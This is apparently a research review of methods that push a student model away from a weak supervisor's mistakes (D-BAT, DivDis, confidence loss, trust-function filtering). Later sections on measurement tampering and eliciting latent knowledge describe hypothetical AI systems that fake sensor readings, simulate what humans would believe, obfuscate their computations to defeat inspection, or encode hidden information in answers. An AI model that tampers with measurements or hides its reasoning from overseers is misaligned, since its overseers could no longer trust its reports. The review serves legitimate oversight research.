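An agreement penalty steers a student away from certain answers, but the student's architecture and earlier training affect which rule it learns instead. *Unraveling the Key Components* proves an extreme version of this. For any set of *n* unlabelled inputs, there are 2*n* − 1 classifiers that fit the labels equally well, agree with one another on no more than half the inputs, and all perform no better than chance.

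A set of classifiers can be as diverse as the objective requires and still not include the correct one. For example, if two photographs both show waterbirds, three classifiers could label them "waterbird, landbird", "landbird, waterbird" and "landbird, landbird". Any two of these classifiers agree on at most one photograph, but none labels both correctly.

Real networks do better than this because they don't choose among all possible rules. In experiments, the second models produced by D-BAT and DivDis still relied on rules that the network learns easily. Whether that helps depends on whether the intended feature is also easy for that network to learn.

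*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* tested this by training both methods with a range of architectures and pretraining methods on two datasets. One was the version of Waterbirds with a complete correlation. The other was Office-Home, a collection of pictures of 65 everyday objects, where the students learned from product photographs and clip art and had to recognise objects in ordinary photographs. The best choice of architecture and pretraining method beat the second-best by 10 to 20 percentage points, and no choice was best on both datasets.

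A network's ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to how well it would do. The most accurate network did significantly worse than the best choice in every case, and the third most accurate failed completely with DivDis on both datasets. A developer therefore can't assume that a stronger student will find the intended feature when it is pushed away from the feature the supervisor uses.

Training more members did not help either. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy stayed at 57.1% whether the ensemble had two members or five. DivDis's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 48.4%, with small changes in between. The researchers used true answers to pick the best member, so accuracy stayed low because none of the extra members had learned the right feature well enough, not because of poor selection.

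A further D-BAT experiment shows that the architecture and the unlabelled data are closely connected. The intended feature was a split of the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. Two other rules also divided the pictures. One is easier to learn for a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a simple network without any special structure for images, and the other is easier for a ResNet-18. In the training set, all three rules give every picture the same label.

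The experiment used two specially made sets of unlabelled pictures. In each set, the correct answer was always the opposite of one spurious rule's answer and unrelated to the other's.

| Spurious rule that is always wrong on the unlabelled pictures | MLP accuracy | ResNet-18 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's easier rule | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The ResNet's easier rule | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Each network did well only when the rule that was easier for it to learn was the one that was always wrong. D-BAT's first model learns the easier rule, and D-BAT then pushes the second model towards the opposite rule. That opposite is correct if the easier rule is always wrong, but it is right only half the time if the easier rule is right half the time.

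In every run, the first and second models had the same architecture. A weak supervisor's architecture would usually differ from its student's, which could help or hurt the student. With an MLP supervisor and a ResNet student, the ResNet might succeed where it failed in the table if the MLP's rule is always wrong, because disagreeing with the supervisor then gives the correct answer. But if the MLP's rule is wrong only occasionally, the ResNet could satisfy the penalty by adopting whichever spurious rule is easiest for it to learn. Pairs with different architectures would be easy and useful to test.

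### Learning from a weak model's mistakes

Another method, from 2020, uses a fixed weak model as its anchor but needs no unlabelled data. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues started from the observation that small models tend to pick up the spurious features in a dataset first. They trained a small language model, froze it, and trained a larger one alongside it as a *product of experts*. For each possible answer, the program multiplies the two models' probabilities, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

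combined probability of answer y = w(y)s(y) / (sum of w × s over all answers)

where *w* is the weak model's probability and *s* is the student's. The training loss applies to the combined probability, but only the student changes. After training, the developer uses the student alone.

An example with 100 correctly labelled photographs shows why this works. A weak model that relies on the background classifies 95 of them correctly, and it always gives its answer a probability of 0.95. The student starts undecided, giving each label a probability of 0.5. When the weak model is right, the combined probability of the correct label is already 0.95, so the gradient on the student is only 0.05. When it is wrong, the combined probability is 0.05 and the gradient is 0.95.

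| Photographs | Total gradient in ordinary training | Total gradient with a product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 95 where bird and background match | 47.5 | 4.75 |
| 5 where they conflict | 2.5 | 4.75 |

The matching photographs push the student towards using the background, and the conflicting ones push it away. With a product of experts, these effects cancel exactly at the start of training, while all 100 photographs still push the student towards using the bird.

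Sanh and colleagues tested the method on sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. Models often predict that it does when the two share most of their words. The larger model did better than an ordinarily trained one on HANS, a test set designed so that this shortcut fails, but was somewhat less accurate on ordinary sentence pairs. The experimenters did not have to specify which feature was spurious.

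The anchor in these experiments was a weak model with its own natural biases, so it resembles a weak supervisor more than D-BAT's first model does. But the method depends on labels that contradict the weak model. If the spurious correlation is complete, the weak model classifies every labelled example correctly, and the labels give the student no reason to use the bird instead of the background. The same happens if the weak model provides the labels. When it assigns its answers a probability of 1, the combined probability is already 1 and the student learns nothing.

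JTT (Just Train Twice), a related method, trains one model and then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. On the original Waterbirds, with both methods tuned for worst-group accuracy, JTT's reported score is 86.7% and DivDis's is 85.6%. When Lee and colleagues removed the exceptions, JTT's score fell to 26.5%, while DivDis reached 82.4%.

A developer who has correct labels for some of the supervisor's mistakes may not need an agreement penalty, because those labels already show the student where the supervisor goes wrong. The penalty's advantage is on inputs that nobody has labelled.

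### From planted features to natural ones

Researchers have also tried some of these methods on datasets without planted spurious features, with mixed results. The largest gains were on Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals. The task is to detect tumours in images from a hospital that supplied no labelled images. Pagliardini and colleagues used D-BAT to raise accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital, and to 88.8% with unlabelled images from a different hospital. DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images.

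It is hard to say what the students learned that made them improve. D-BAT's penalty was very weak on this dataset, with a strength of 0.000001. The ResNet-50 also adjusts its internal averages to the images it processes, so running the new hospital's images through it during training might account for some of the gain. If the spurious feature had been planted, the experimenters could have randomised it to check whether the students still relied on it.

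On Office-Home, D-BAT's accuracy was 51.1% and ordinary training's was 50.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Clip art and product photographs may have no single spurious feature for a second model to avoid.

Lee and colleagues' experiment on detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays falls somewhere between the two. Many patients in the dataset had already received treatment, so their X-rays show a thin drain, and a classifier can learn to look for the drain. This feature occurred naturally in the data, but the researchers knew about it and chose unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain. DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737 on patients without a drain and lowered it slightly, from 0.904 to 0.902, on patients with one.

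The change is in the right direction, and this case is much more realistic than a car underneath a handwritten digit. But the improvement is far smaller than the gains on most of the planted datasets. One reason may be that a collapsed lung is hard to see, just as tiny trucks were hard for D-BAT's students to recognise.

Planted features are also unusually easy to separate. The digit and the vehicle occupy different halves of the image, and either one is enough to answer every training example. A weak supervisor's errors may be harder to separate from what it gets right. An essay grader might give too much credit for length and a confident tone, but good essays are often longer and more confident than bad ones. A student model trained to disagree with that grader could mark down essays for being thorough. Researchers couldn't test for this by randomising half of the essay, as they can with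 the images, so they would need reliable grades from somebody else.

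## Experiments with real weak supervisors

When the supervisor is a small language model, researchers haven't planted its mistakes, so they don't know in advance which misleading features cause them. No published experiment seems to have penalised a student for agreeing with such a supervisor. It would be cheap to try, because the Claude agents described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, can test such ideas on their own, and Anthropic puts their cost at about $22 per hour of research. For now, the nearest evidence comes from students that disagreed with their supervisors without being penalised for agreeing, and from ensembles whose members learned to disagree with one another.

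### How students disagree without a penalty

Burns and colleagues trained students only to match a weak supervisor's labels, without encouraging them to disagree, and measured how often each student and its supervisor gave the same answer to test questions. Agreement was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor only as often as the supervisor was right, so agreement above that level means the student copied some of the supervisor's mistakes.

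These measurements also say something about the quality of the disagreements. The 22 language datasets in the study cover subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, and all of them have two possible answers, so the earlier accuracy formula applies. Solving it for the precision of disagreement gives

q = 1/2 + (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / 2d

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, so more than half of their disagreements must have been corrections. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate two patterns that Burns and colleagues describe. In this example, the supervisor answers 70 of 100 questions correctly.

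| Student | Agreements | Corrections | New mistakes | Accuracy | Precision (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees more often than the supervisor is right | 84 | 12 | 4 | 78% | 0.75 |
| Agrees less often than the student itself is right | 80 | 18 | 2 | 86% | 0.90 |

A precision above one half supports the proposal, but it describes only the disagreements that remained after the student was trained to agree with its supervisor. The student probably had its strongest reasons to differ in those cases, and a penalty on agreement would add disagreements with weaker reasons. In the first row, the student still shares 18 mistakes and 66 correct answers with its supervisor. If a penalty forced ten more disagreements, the student would gain only if at least six of them were among the 18 mistakes. If it chose the ten at random, about two would be.

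Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones. This surprised the experimenters, because larger models have more capacity to reproduce the mistakes and had been trained to do so without early stopping. They suggest that a pretrained model may not easily fit a smaller model's errors, at least when fine-tuned on limited data. If the trend continues, stronger students will need less training to disagree with their supervisors. The trend may not hold for human supervisors, however, because the text used to train large models contains many human errors.

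Students also copied the supervisor more as training went on. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell, even during the first pass through the training data. Stopping when that accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 0.15 on the language datasets and about 0.05 on the task of predicting which response people prefer, but finding the peak requires true labels. Using the supervisor's labels to choose the stopping point lost about 0.10 of the 0.15 gain.

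So a pretrained student seems to learn the supervisor's correct answers before its mistakes. This is more encouraging than the earlier argument about mallards in forests, where early stopping preserved the mistakes, presumably because these students already knew a lot about the questions.

### Rewarding confidence instead of disagreement

The most successful method that Burns and colleagues tried on the language datasets builds on what the student already knows. Their *confidence loss* trains the student partly on the supervisor's labels and partly on its own current answers. EleutherAI, a research group that works on openly available models, writes the simplest version as

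L = (1 − α) × (cross-entropy with the supervisor's label) + α × (cross-entropy with the student's own answer)

The student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to yes or no, and α sets how much weight that answer gets. EleutherAI's version puts the cut-off between yes and no at the median of the student's latest 32 predictions, so about half of them round to yes and half to no. This discourages the student from becoming confident by answering yes to everything.

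The loss lets a student disagree with its supervisor but does not reward it for disagreeing. The table compares this loss with an agreement penalty of −log(1 − p), with λ at 0.5, by showing the probability that a flexible student would end up assigning to the supervisor's answer under each. The probabilities are for a supervisor that gives its own answer a probability of 0.7, with α and the cut-off both at 0.5 and the labelled and unlabelled inputs drawn from the same source.

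| The student's initial leaning | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Agreement penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the supervisor's answer | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Against the supervisor's answer | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The confidence loss strengthens whichever leaning the student has, so a student that starts out agreeing with the supervisor comes to agree more firmly. An agreement penalty lowers the probability the student gives to the supervisor's label, whichever way the student leans. It would work better than the confidence loss only if the student's own leanings were mostly wrong in the same way as the supervisor's.

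With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On many of these datasets, the student recovered almost the entire gap. Students' agreement with the supervisor fell significantly, mainly because they copied fewer of its mistakes. In a handful of the most successful cases, the student matched the true answers more often than it matched the supervisor's labels, as in the second row of the first table.

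Burns and colleagues checked their methods against true answers many times during development, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets aside until the end, so tuning probably does not explain the result. A more serious limitation is that many of these tasks were easy for GPT-4. In a test on seven of the datasets, showing the largest models five correct examples in a prompt worked about as well on many tasks as fine-tuning them on true labels. The loss strengthens a student's existing leanings, so it is best suited to a student like this, which already leans strongly towards the correct answers.

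The gain also depended on the size of the gap between the models. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. EleutherAI later tested the confidence loss with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. They started with 25 datasets and dropped four on which every model was nearly perfect. Students outperformed their supervisors on all of the remaining 21, and the confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16. But the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135), presumably because the confidence loss did much worse on some of the other five.

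EleutherAI estimate that their models fall in the range of sizes where Burns and colleagues also found little effect, so this result is not a failed replication of the jump to 0.8. Still, a developer can't rely on the confidence loss to help models of this size.

EleutherAI also tried giving the student's own predictions more weight by having a trained student relabel the data, then training a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this did not consistently improve results. EleutherAI concludes that ordinary training may already bring out nearly all of the larger model's knowledge about these tasks. If so, an agreement penalty would help little, because it can remove copied mistakes without adding the knowledge the student lacks.

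### When the misleading feature is the salient one

A student's leanings help only if they favour true answers. The earlier experiment on political statements, where most methods tracked political leaning instead of factual correctness, is part of a larger study, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, which Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) summarise in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested how a language model answers when developers ask it for true answers but have no labels for the task, or have labels only for a much easier one. The study had no weak supervisor, and nothing pushed any model to disagree.

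One test used mathematics problems that each had one correct and one incorrect solution, with a distracting feature added to one of the two at random. When the feature was a character in the prompt who agreed with the solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Adding punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing the tense of the solution by less than two. The experimenters suspect that agreement with a character is more noticeable to the model than grammar.

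The other tests used features that occur naturally. For a collection of reader comments from a news site, the prompt asked whether each comment was sexually explicit. All but one method gave answers that matched the comments' toxicity about as well as, or better than, their explicitness. The exception repeatedly feeds the model's own answers back to it as examples.

Canavan and colleagues hoped an ensemble would help, since one of several salient features might be the intended one. Each member of the ensemble was a *probe*, which scores a statement by measuring the model's internal activations along one direction. They combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the directions along which the activations varied most (found by principal component analysis, or PCA). They didn't use a loss to make the probes differ, so the variety came only from the choice of directions.

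The probes' weights came from one of two rules. The consensus rule adds probes one at a time and reverses any that disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the statements, which is roughly the opposite of a disagreement penalty. The other rule weights probes by how well they do on an easy labelled task, deciding which of two numbers is larger. A probe with an area under the curve of 0.9 on that task gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance, but a single such probe among 127 at chance would still have only 30% of the total weight.

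On the political statements, the PCA ensembles were the only method whose answers did not track political leaning more closely than factual correctness. On the reader comments, they failed, as did almost every other method. An ensemble can therefore contain enough information to avoid relying on a salient feature, but neither way of weighting its members was reliable. The second weighting rule also illustrates a risk in disambiguation, because it uses correct labels from a task so easy that many features may do well on it.

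Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test any weak-to-strong methods, but they point out that those methods use confidence losses similar to some of the techniques that failed. If political leaning is the most salient feature for a student, the confidence loss would probably make the student rely on it more. A penalty for agreeing with the supervisor could help if the supervisor also relied on political leaning, but if the supervisor relied on something else, such as a statement's length, the penalty could push the student towards political leaning.

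### When the supervisor learned from skewed data

Liu and colleagues worked out when a student will outperform a supervisor whose errors come from a spurious correlation. Students gained less when the photographs the supervisor labelled for them differed in balance from the photographs it was trained on. As the labelled photographs became more balanced, students of a supervisor trained on skewed photographs gained less, while students of a supervisor trained on balanced photographs did better.

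Their theory explains why. Call the share of photographs that break the usual pattern, such as mallards in forests, the *minority share*. In the simplest case, the student has plenty of photographs and represents typical and atypical backgrounds in an entirely different way from the supervisor. The errors are then proportional to

supervisor: k + M × (minority share in the test − minority share in the supervisor's training data)²

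student: 1 + M × (minority share in the photographs it learns from − minority share in the supervisor's training data)²

Here *k* is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of the supervisor's representation of backgrounds. *M* measures how far apart ordinary and minority photographs are in that representation. The table uses *k* = 2 and a test in which half the photographs are minority ones.

| Minority share in the supervisor's training data | Minority share in the student's photographs | M | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
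|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 50% | 10 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 10% | 20 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

With matching sets, the student's error is a quarter of the supervisor's. In the last row, the student does worse than its supervisor, and no number of additional photographs would change that. The gain is also larger when the two models represent backgrounds differently, because the student can then reproduce fewer of the supervisor's errors. Choosing a different kind of model therefore lowers agreement without adding a penalty to the loss.

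This theory assumes the supervisor could have learned to recognise birds perfectly but was trained on too few examples, with noisy labels. A supervisor that has no way of recognising birds would make more consistent mistakes, so the theory is probably too optimistic about such a supervisor.

For mismatched sets, Liu and colleagues propose a second round of training, which they tested with five pretrained vision models in various pairings. After a student has learned from the supervisor's labels, the program picks out the photographs on which the student is most confident and retrains it on the supervisor's labels for those alone. The second round uses the *generalized cross-entropy* loss:

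ℓ = (1 − p^q) / q

Here *p* is the student's probability for the supervisor's label and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1 (not the precision of disagreement). This loss multiplies each label's ordinary cross-entropy gradient by p^q. If *q* is 0.5, a label that the student gives a probability of 0.9 keeps 95% of its gradient, while one that it gives 0.1 keeps only 32%. Like the confidence loss, this makes it easier for the student to keep disagreeing with the supervisor but does not push it to disagree.

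Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models, dataset and mismatch. The mean improvement, relative to ordinary weak-to-strong training, was:

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| Faces (age, with gender as the spurious feature) | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| Objects against misleading backgrounds | 11.7% | – |

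These are good results for a method that needs no trusted labels and no information about which photographs break the pattern. When the supervisor had learned from skewed data and the student's photographs were balanced, though, choosing confident examples mattered much more than changing the loss to penalise agreement. On Waterbirds, retraining on all the photographs instead of the confident ones lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, while going back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 2.4. The confident subset contained fewer minority photographs, so selection made the student's data more like the supervisor's.

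The student improved partly by not training on photographs of mallards in forests, which an agreement penalty needs. The supervisor labels these photographs badly, so the first approach leaves their labels out and the penalty reverses them.

### Choosing which labels to trust

Leaving out bad labels works better if a developer can identify them directly. Uzunoğlu and colleagues identified bad labels with trust functions, the small networks described earlier that predict from the supervisor's activations whether its answer is right. They trained one on general-knowledge questions with known answers, applied it to five other multiple-choice datasets, and trained students on the labels it rated highest. The table gives average test accuracy for the largest student in each of two model families. The supervisors were the smallest models in the same families, with accuracies of 43.1% and 52.6%.

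| Labels used to train the student | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Supervisor's labels on random questions | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Labels on which two weak supervisors agreed | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Labels with the highest trust | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| The same number of true labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Training on trusted labels was statistically indistinguishable from training on true labels for five of eight students of various sizes, better for one and worse for two. Its advantage over training on random labels was large for OLMo2-13B but only about one point for Qwen3-14B, because training on random labels already worked very well for that model.

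Most of this would not show up in PGR, because both students were far more accurate than their supervisors before any training. An untrained OLMo2-13B would have a PGR of 0.81, and one trained on random labels 0.83. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead start from the untrained student's accuracy and measure how much of the improvement from true labels a method recovers. On that scale, random labels score 12% and trusted labels 96%. Any test of an agreement penalty on a capable pretrained student should also report the untrained student's accuracy, since readers might otherwise credit the penalty with accuracy the student already had.

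On mathematics, the supervisor was much weaker and the trusted labels were less reliable, with only 69% correct. A Qwen3-4B student still scored 22.0% on hard problems, compared with 19.6% with random labels and 22.9% with true labels.

EleutherAI had tried to filter labels without any true answers. They fitted simple probes to predict the supervisor's labels from the student's activations, then dropped the labels that differed most strongly from the probes' predictions, usually about 10% of the data. Students did worse than with no filtering. The two studies differ in several ways, but a likely reason for the different outcomes is that a trust function is trained on known examples of the supervisor being right and wrong, whereas EleutherAI's probes were fitted to the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. An agreement penalty without trusted labels has much the same limitation.

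*DC-W2S* (2026) also selects from noisy labels, for models that grade the steps of biological reasoning. It chooses examples partly by their position relative to the boundary between answers.

With all of these filters, students still learn to match their supervisor on every label that remains, and they are free to agree or disagree on the rest. Dropping a doubtful label is therefore safer than penalising agreement with it. Suppose a supervisor has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If the developer drops its answer, the student falls back on what it knows, whereas a penalty strong enough to reverse the answer teaches the student something that is wrong 60% of the time.

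Penalising agreement only where a trust function marks the supervisor as probably wrong would avoid this. In the general-knowledge experiments, the supervisor was 52.6% accurate, but 98% of the labels that the trust function kept were correct. If it had kept half of all the labels, and the supervisor was equally accurate on the training questions, then only about 7% of the discarded labels would have been correct, and a penalty on those questions alone would have a precision of about 0.93. The student would still have to pick the right answer from the remaining choices, and it may know most of those answers without any penalty. Simply leaving out the doubtful labels brought OLMo2-13B within 0.3 points of its accuracy with true labels.

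### When the sensors can be fooled

In *measurement tampering detection*, the weak supervisor is a set of measurements. For example, several sensors might report whether a diamond is still in its vault, but the AI system that controls the vault can interfere with them, such as by replacing a camera feed. The developer has some trusted cases in which the sensors are accurate. In other cases the system may have faked the readings, and the task is to detect whether the diamond is really there when the sensors report that it is.

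This resembles training on easy photographs. In the trusted cases, the sensors show the diamond exactly when it is there, so the spurious correlation is complete. A model that has learned only to predict the sensors will be wrong whenever their readings are successfully faked.

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on two datasets built for this problem, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories. They used small language models with 350 million and one billion parameters. They trained two ensemble members together to disagree with each other, rather than training a student to disagree with its weak supervisor. The members learned from the trusted cases and treated the untrusted ones as unlabelled, so the loss never used the untrusted cases' measurements, which might have been faked. Training started from a model that had already been trained to predict the measurements.

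Nobody tampers with the sensors when the outcome is good, so the two features can conflict only when a bad outcome looks good. Daniels and colleagues therefore kept only the half of ACE's penalty that trains the first member to call the selected cases bad and the second to call them good. The one-way conflict also solves disambiguation without extra labels, because the developer wants the member that answers "bad" when the two disagree. Most weak supervisors, however, make mistakes in both directions, such as one that judges birds by their backgrounds.

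The main competing method, *probing for evidence of tampering*, relies on some attempts at tampering failing. If an intruder fools two sensors but misses a third, the readings contradict one another. The method trains a probe to distinguish untrusted cases with contradictory readings from trusted cases, then uses the probe to look for similar signs of tampering where all the sensors agree. In this study, the method reached an area under the curve of 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories, the best result on both.

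ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on Diamond in a Vault. On Generated Stories, it did worse than the probe but substantially better than the two simple baselines, which were a detector trained only on trusted cases and the model's own prediction of the measurements. DivDis also beat both baselines on both datasets but did worse than ACE, especially on Generated Stories. These results are averages over eight runs, with the loss weights chosen without using true labels from the untrusted cases.

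The results are the best evidence so far that imposed disagreement can correct something like a weak supervisor on a language task. However, the conditions were favourable, because about 10% of the untrusted cases were fakes and the version of ACE that Daniels and colleagues used assumed a minimum of 10%. The probe also scored higher than in the original benchmark, where it scored 0.95 and 0.86. Daniels and colleagues suspect random differences in training and warn against comparing figures across the two studies.

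The untrusted cases were also generally harder than the trusted ones, even without tampering. Members could therefore have learned to disagree about difficult cases instead of faked ones. Daniels and colleagues suggest adding a term that makes the model represent trusted and untrusted cases more similarly.

Anchored ACE would replace the second member with the sensors and select only from untrusted cases in which every sensor reports a good outcome. Nobody seems to have tried this either, although these datasets contain everything required, including true outcomes for checking the result.

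Unlike probing for tampering, ACE does not depend on failed tampering attempts. Daniels and colleagues suggest that disagreement could therefore be useful against a system capable enough never to leave a contradictory reading. They have not yet tested this, because both of their datasets contain failed attempts.

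## Worst-case arguments from the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Tampering is hardest to correct when it leaves no sign that a person could recognise. In their Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how a developer could find out what happened in such a case.

Their example again involves an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One model, the *predictor*, takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good to them. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. Under one, a thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the video would look perfect.

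To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the theft somewhere in its calculations. The developer therefore trains a second network, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal activations. The developer has reliable answers to train on only for simple plans that people understand.

Two kinds of reporter would fit those answers. A *direct translator* translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. People label simple plans correctly, so both reporters have the same training loss on them. If people mislabel even a few plans, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies their mistakes.

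In this example, the person is the weak supervisor and the reporter is the student. A human simulator has learned the supervisor's feature, and a direct translator has learned the intended one. An agreement penalty would use people's answers on complicated plans as the anchor, and the developer would hope that pushing the reporter away from those answers makes it a direct translator.

Suppose 1,000 unlabelled plans all have videos that look fine, but 20 of the plans hide a theft. The human simulator answers "safe" every time. The direct translator answers "stolen" for the 20 thefts, so it has a slightly lower penalty. But any reporter that answers "stolen" more than 20 times has an even lower penalty.

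### Reporters that disagree without being truthful

The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) groups most of them into families and gives counterexamples to each. Two of these counterexamples concern methods closely related to the agreement penalty, but applying them to the penalty itself is an inference.

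One family of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary more. If two plans produce the same video but only one involves a theft, a human simulator gives the same answer to both, while a direct translator gives different answers. The Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's activations as a source of random numbers to pick one of the explanations a person would consider consistent with the video.

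This reporter would also do well under an agreement penalty. People are nearly certain about simple plans, so the reporter almost always gives the right answer on the labelled data. If people think that each complicated plan has a 2% chance of hiding a theft, it answers "stolen" for about 20 of the 1,000. That is the right number, so a developer who trained the reporter to reach the correct disagreement rate would not notice a problem. But on average only 0.4 of those 20 plans would involve a real theft, and the reporter's accuracy would be about 96%, below the human simulator's 98%.

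A developer could try to reward only disagreements that carry useful information. Several prize-winning proposals were similar and involved training another model to perform a task using the reporter's answers. The Alignment Research Center objects that a reporter could encode information in the wording of its answers, or in arbitrary answers to questions that people cannot settle. Restricting the wording and checking answers for consistency makes this harder. The remaining counterexample must also assume that some details of the world stay free to serve as a code, so this version would at least be harder to defeat than a plain agreement penalty.

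Other proposals compared the reporter's internals with those of a model that predicts human behaviour. For instance, a developer might check how easily a second network could predict people's reactions from the reporter's activations. The Center's counterexample is an *obfuscated* human simulator, which gives the same answers as an ordinary one but scrambles its calculations so that no other model can use them. If simulating a person is much simpler than direct translation, a scrambled simulation can still be simpler than direct translation.

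An agreement penalty compares only answers, so obfuscating a human simulator's workings would not lower its penalty. Obfuscation becomes a problem if the developer also inspects the reporter's workings to rule out bad ways of disagreeing. A reporter could calculate what a person would believe and then change some of the answers, and the inspection might not reveal that it had simulated the person.

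The easiest way to change the answers is to add an exception. Suppose a reporter answers as a person would, but gives the opposite answer when a plan runs past midnight. If no labelled plan runs past midnight, this reporter fits every label. There are a great many such *altered simulators*. With 20 yes-or-no properties of a plan, an exception can require, forbid or ignore each property, which gives about 3.5 billion possible exceptions. Among those that never apply to a labelled plan, the penalty is lowest for the ones that cover the most unlabelled plans, whether or not they catch any thefts.

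Christiano and colleagues set aside reporters with arbitrary exceptions, such as one that answers correctly except when the year is 2022, when it says "banana". They expect realistic *regularisation*, which favours simpler models, to deal with these reporters. This expectation is reasonable for ordinary training, where an exception makes the model more complicated without improving its fit. But an exception lowers the loss under an agreement penalty, so altered simulators are a more serious objection to the penalty than to the training method that Christiano and colleagues analysed.

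### Does the worst case matter?

Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible situation in which it fails, even an unlikely one. They do this because a method that works on human-level systems might stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that any method could meet this standard.

The worst case may never arise. The counterexamples show that a bad reporter can have a low loss, but not that training would find one. That depends largely on whether direct translation is simpler than human simulation. A human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator only needs to find human concepts within the predictor. If the predictor already represents diamonds and thieves much as people do, the direct translator could easily be simpler.

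The comparison changes as the predictor's concepts move away from human ones. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. Their predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of a few kinds of moving object. A direct translator has to store the exact cell pattern of each object, whereas a human simulator needs only the rules by which people expect objects to behave. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is simpler.

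Nobody knows which situation future models will be in, but the reply works better against some counterexamples than others. An obfuscated simulator would be a fairly unusual result of training, while an altered simulator requires only a property that is common among the unlabelled plans and absent from the labelled ones. Ordinary image classifiers seem to have found shortcuts of this kind when D-BAT's penalty was too strong, so this failure does not require superhuman systems. However, ACE did well at detecting measurement tampering in small language models, though under favourable conditions.

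### Natural concepts and low-density boundaries

ACE tends to place the boundary between answers where examples are sparse, which is one reason to expect it to learn meaningful concepts instead of arbitrary exceptions. It does so because each member is trained towards a target of 0 or 1 on every selected input. A member whose boundary runs close to such an input gives the target a probability near 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69. If the boundary moves away until the probability is 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05.

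Daniels and colleagues assume that human concepts have their boundaries there too. To support this, they appeal to the *natural abstractions hypothesis*, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because the world divides up in certain ways.

This low-density argument works well against the randomising reporter, which may give opposite answers about almost identical plans, so its boundary passes through regions with many plans. The argument is less effective against altered simulators. For example, if most plans take either a few minutes or a whole night, few plans lie near the boundary between those that run past midnight and those that don't.

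A preference for natural concepts also does not rule out the human simulator. "Would look safe to a person" and "would look safe to an expert who checked carefully" are both natural concepts, and a model trained on human writing has probably learned something like the first. The preference could lead a student from the first concept to the second without reaching "is safe".

One prize-winning proposal offers some hope of separating truth from appearance by similar means. Suppose a robber repeatedly puts up a screen showing a picture of the untouched room, each time twice as fast as the last. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so nobody watching can notice it. A direct translator gives much the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but a human simulator abruptly changes from "stolen" to "safe". Penalising a model for sudden changes in its answers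 should therefore favour the direct translator.

The Alignment Research Center replies that this works only if similar activations in the predictor represent similar situations. A predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. The low-density argument has the same weakness, because whether inputs form clusters, and where the gaps between them fall, depends on how the model represents the inputs. Before relying on the argument, a developer could at least check whether familiar concepts form separate clusters in a particular pretrained model.

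### What a few trusted labels can settle

If an ensemble contains both a human simulator and a direct translator, a few correct labels might be enough to tell them apart, but the labels would have to cover cases in which an ordinary observer is wrong. To get such labels, Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator knows what happened, so the operator's labels can be correct when the observers' labels would be wrong.

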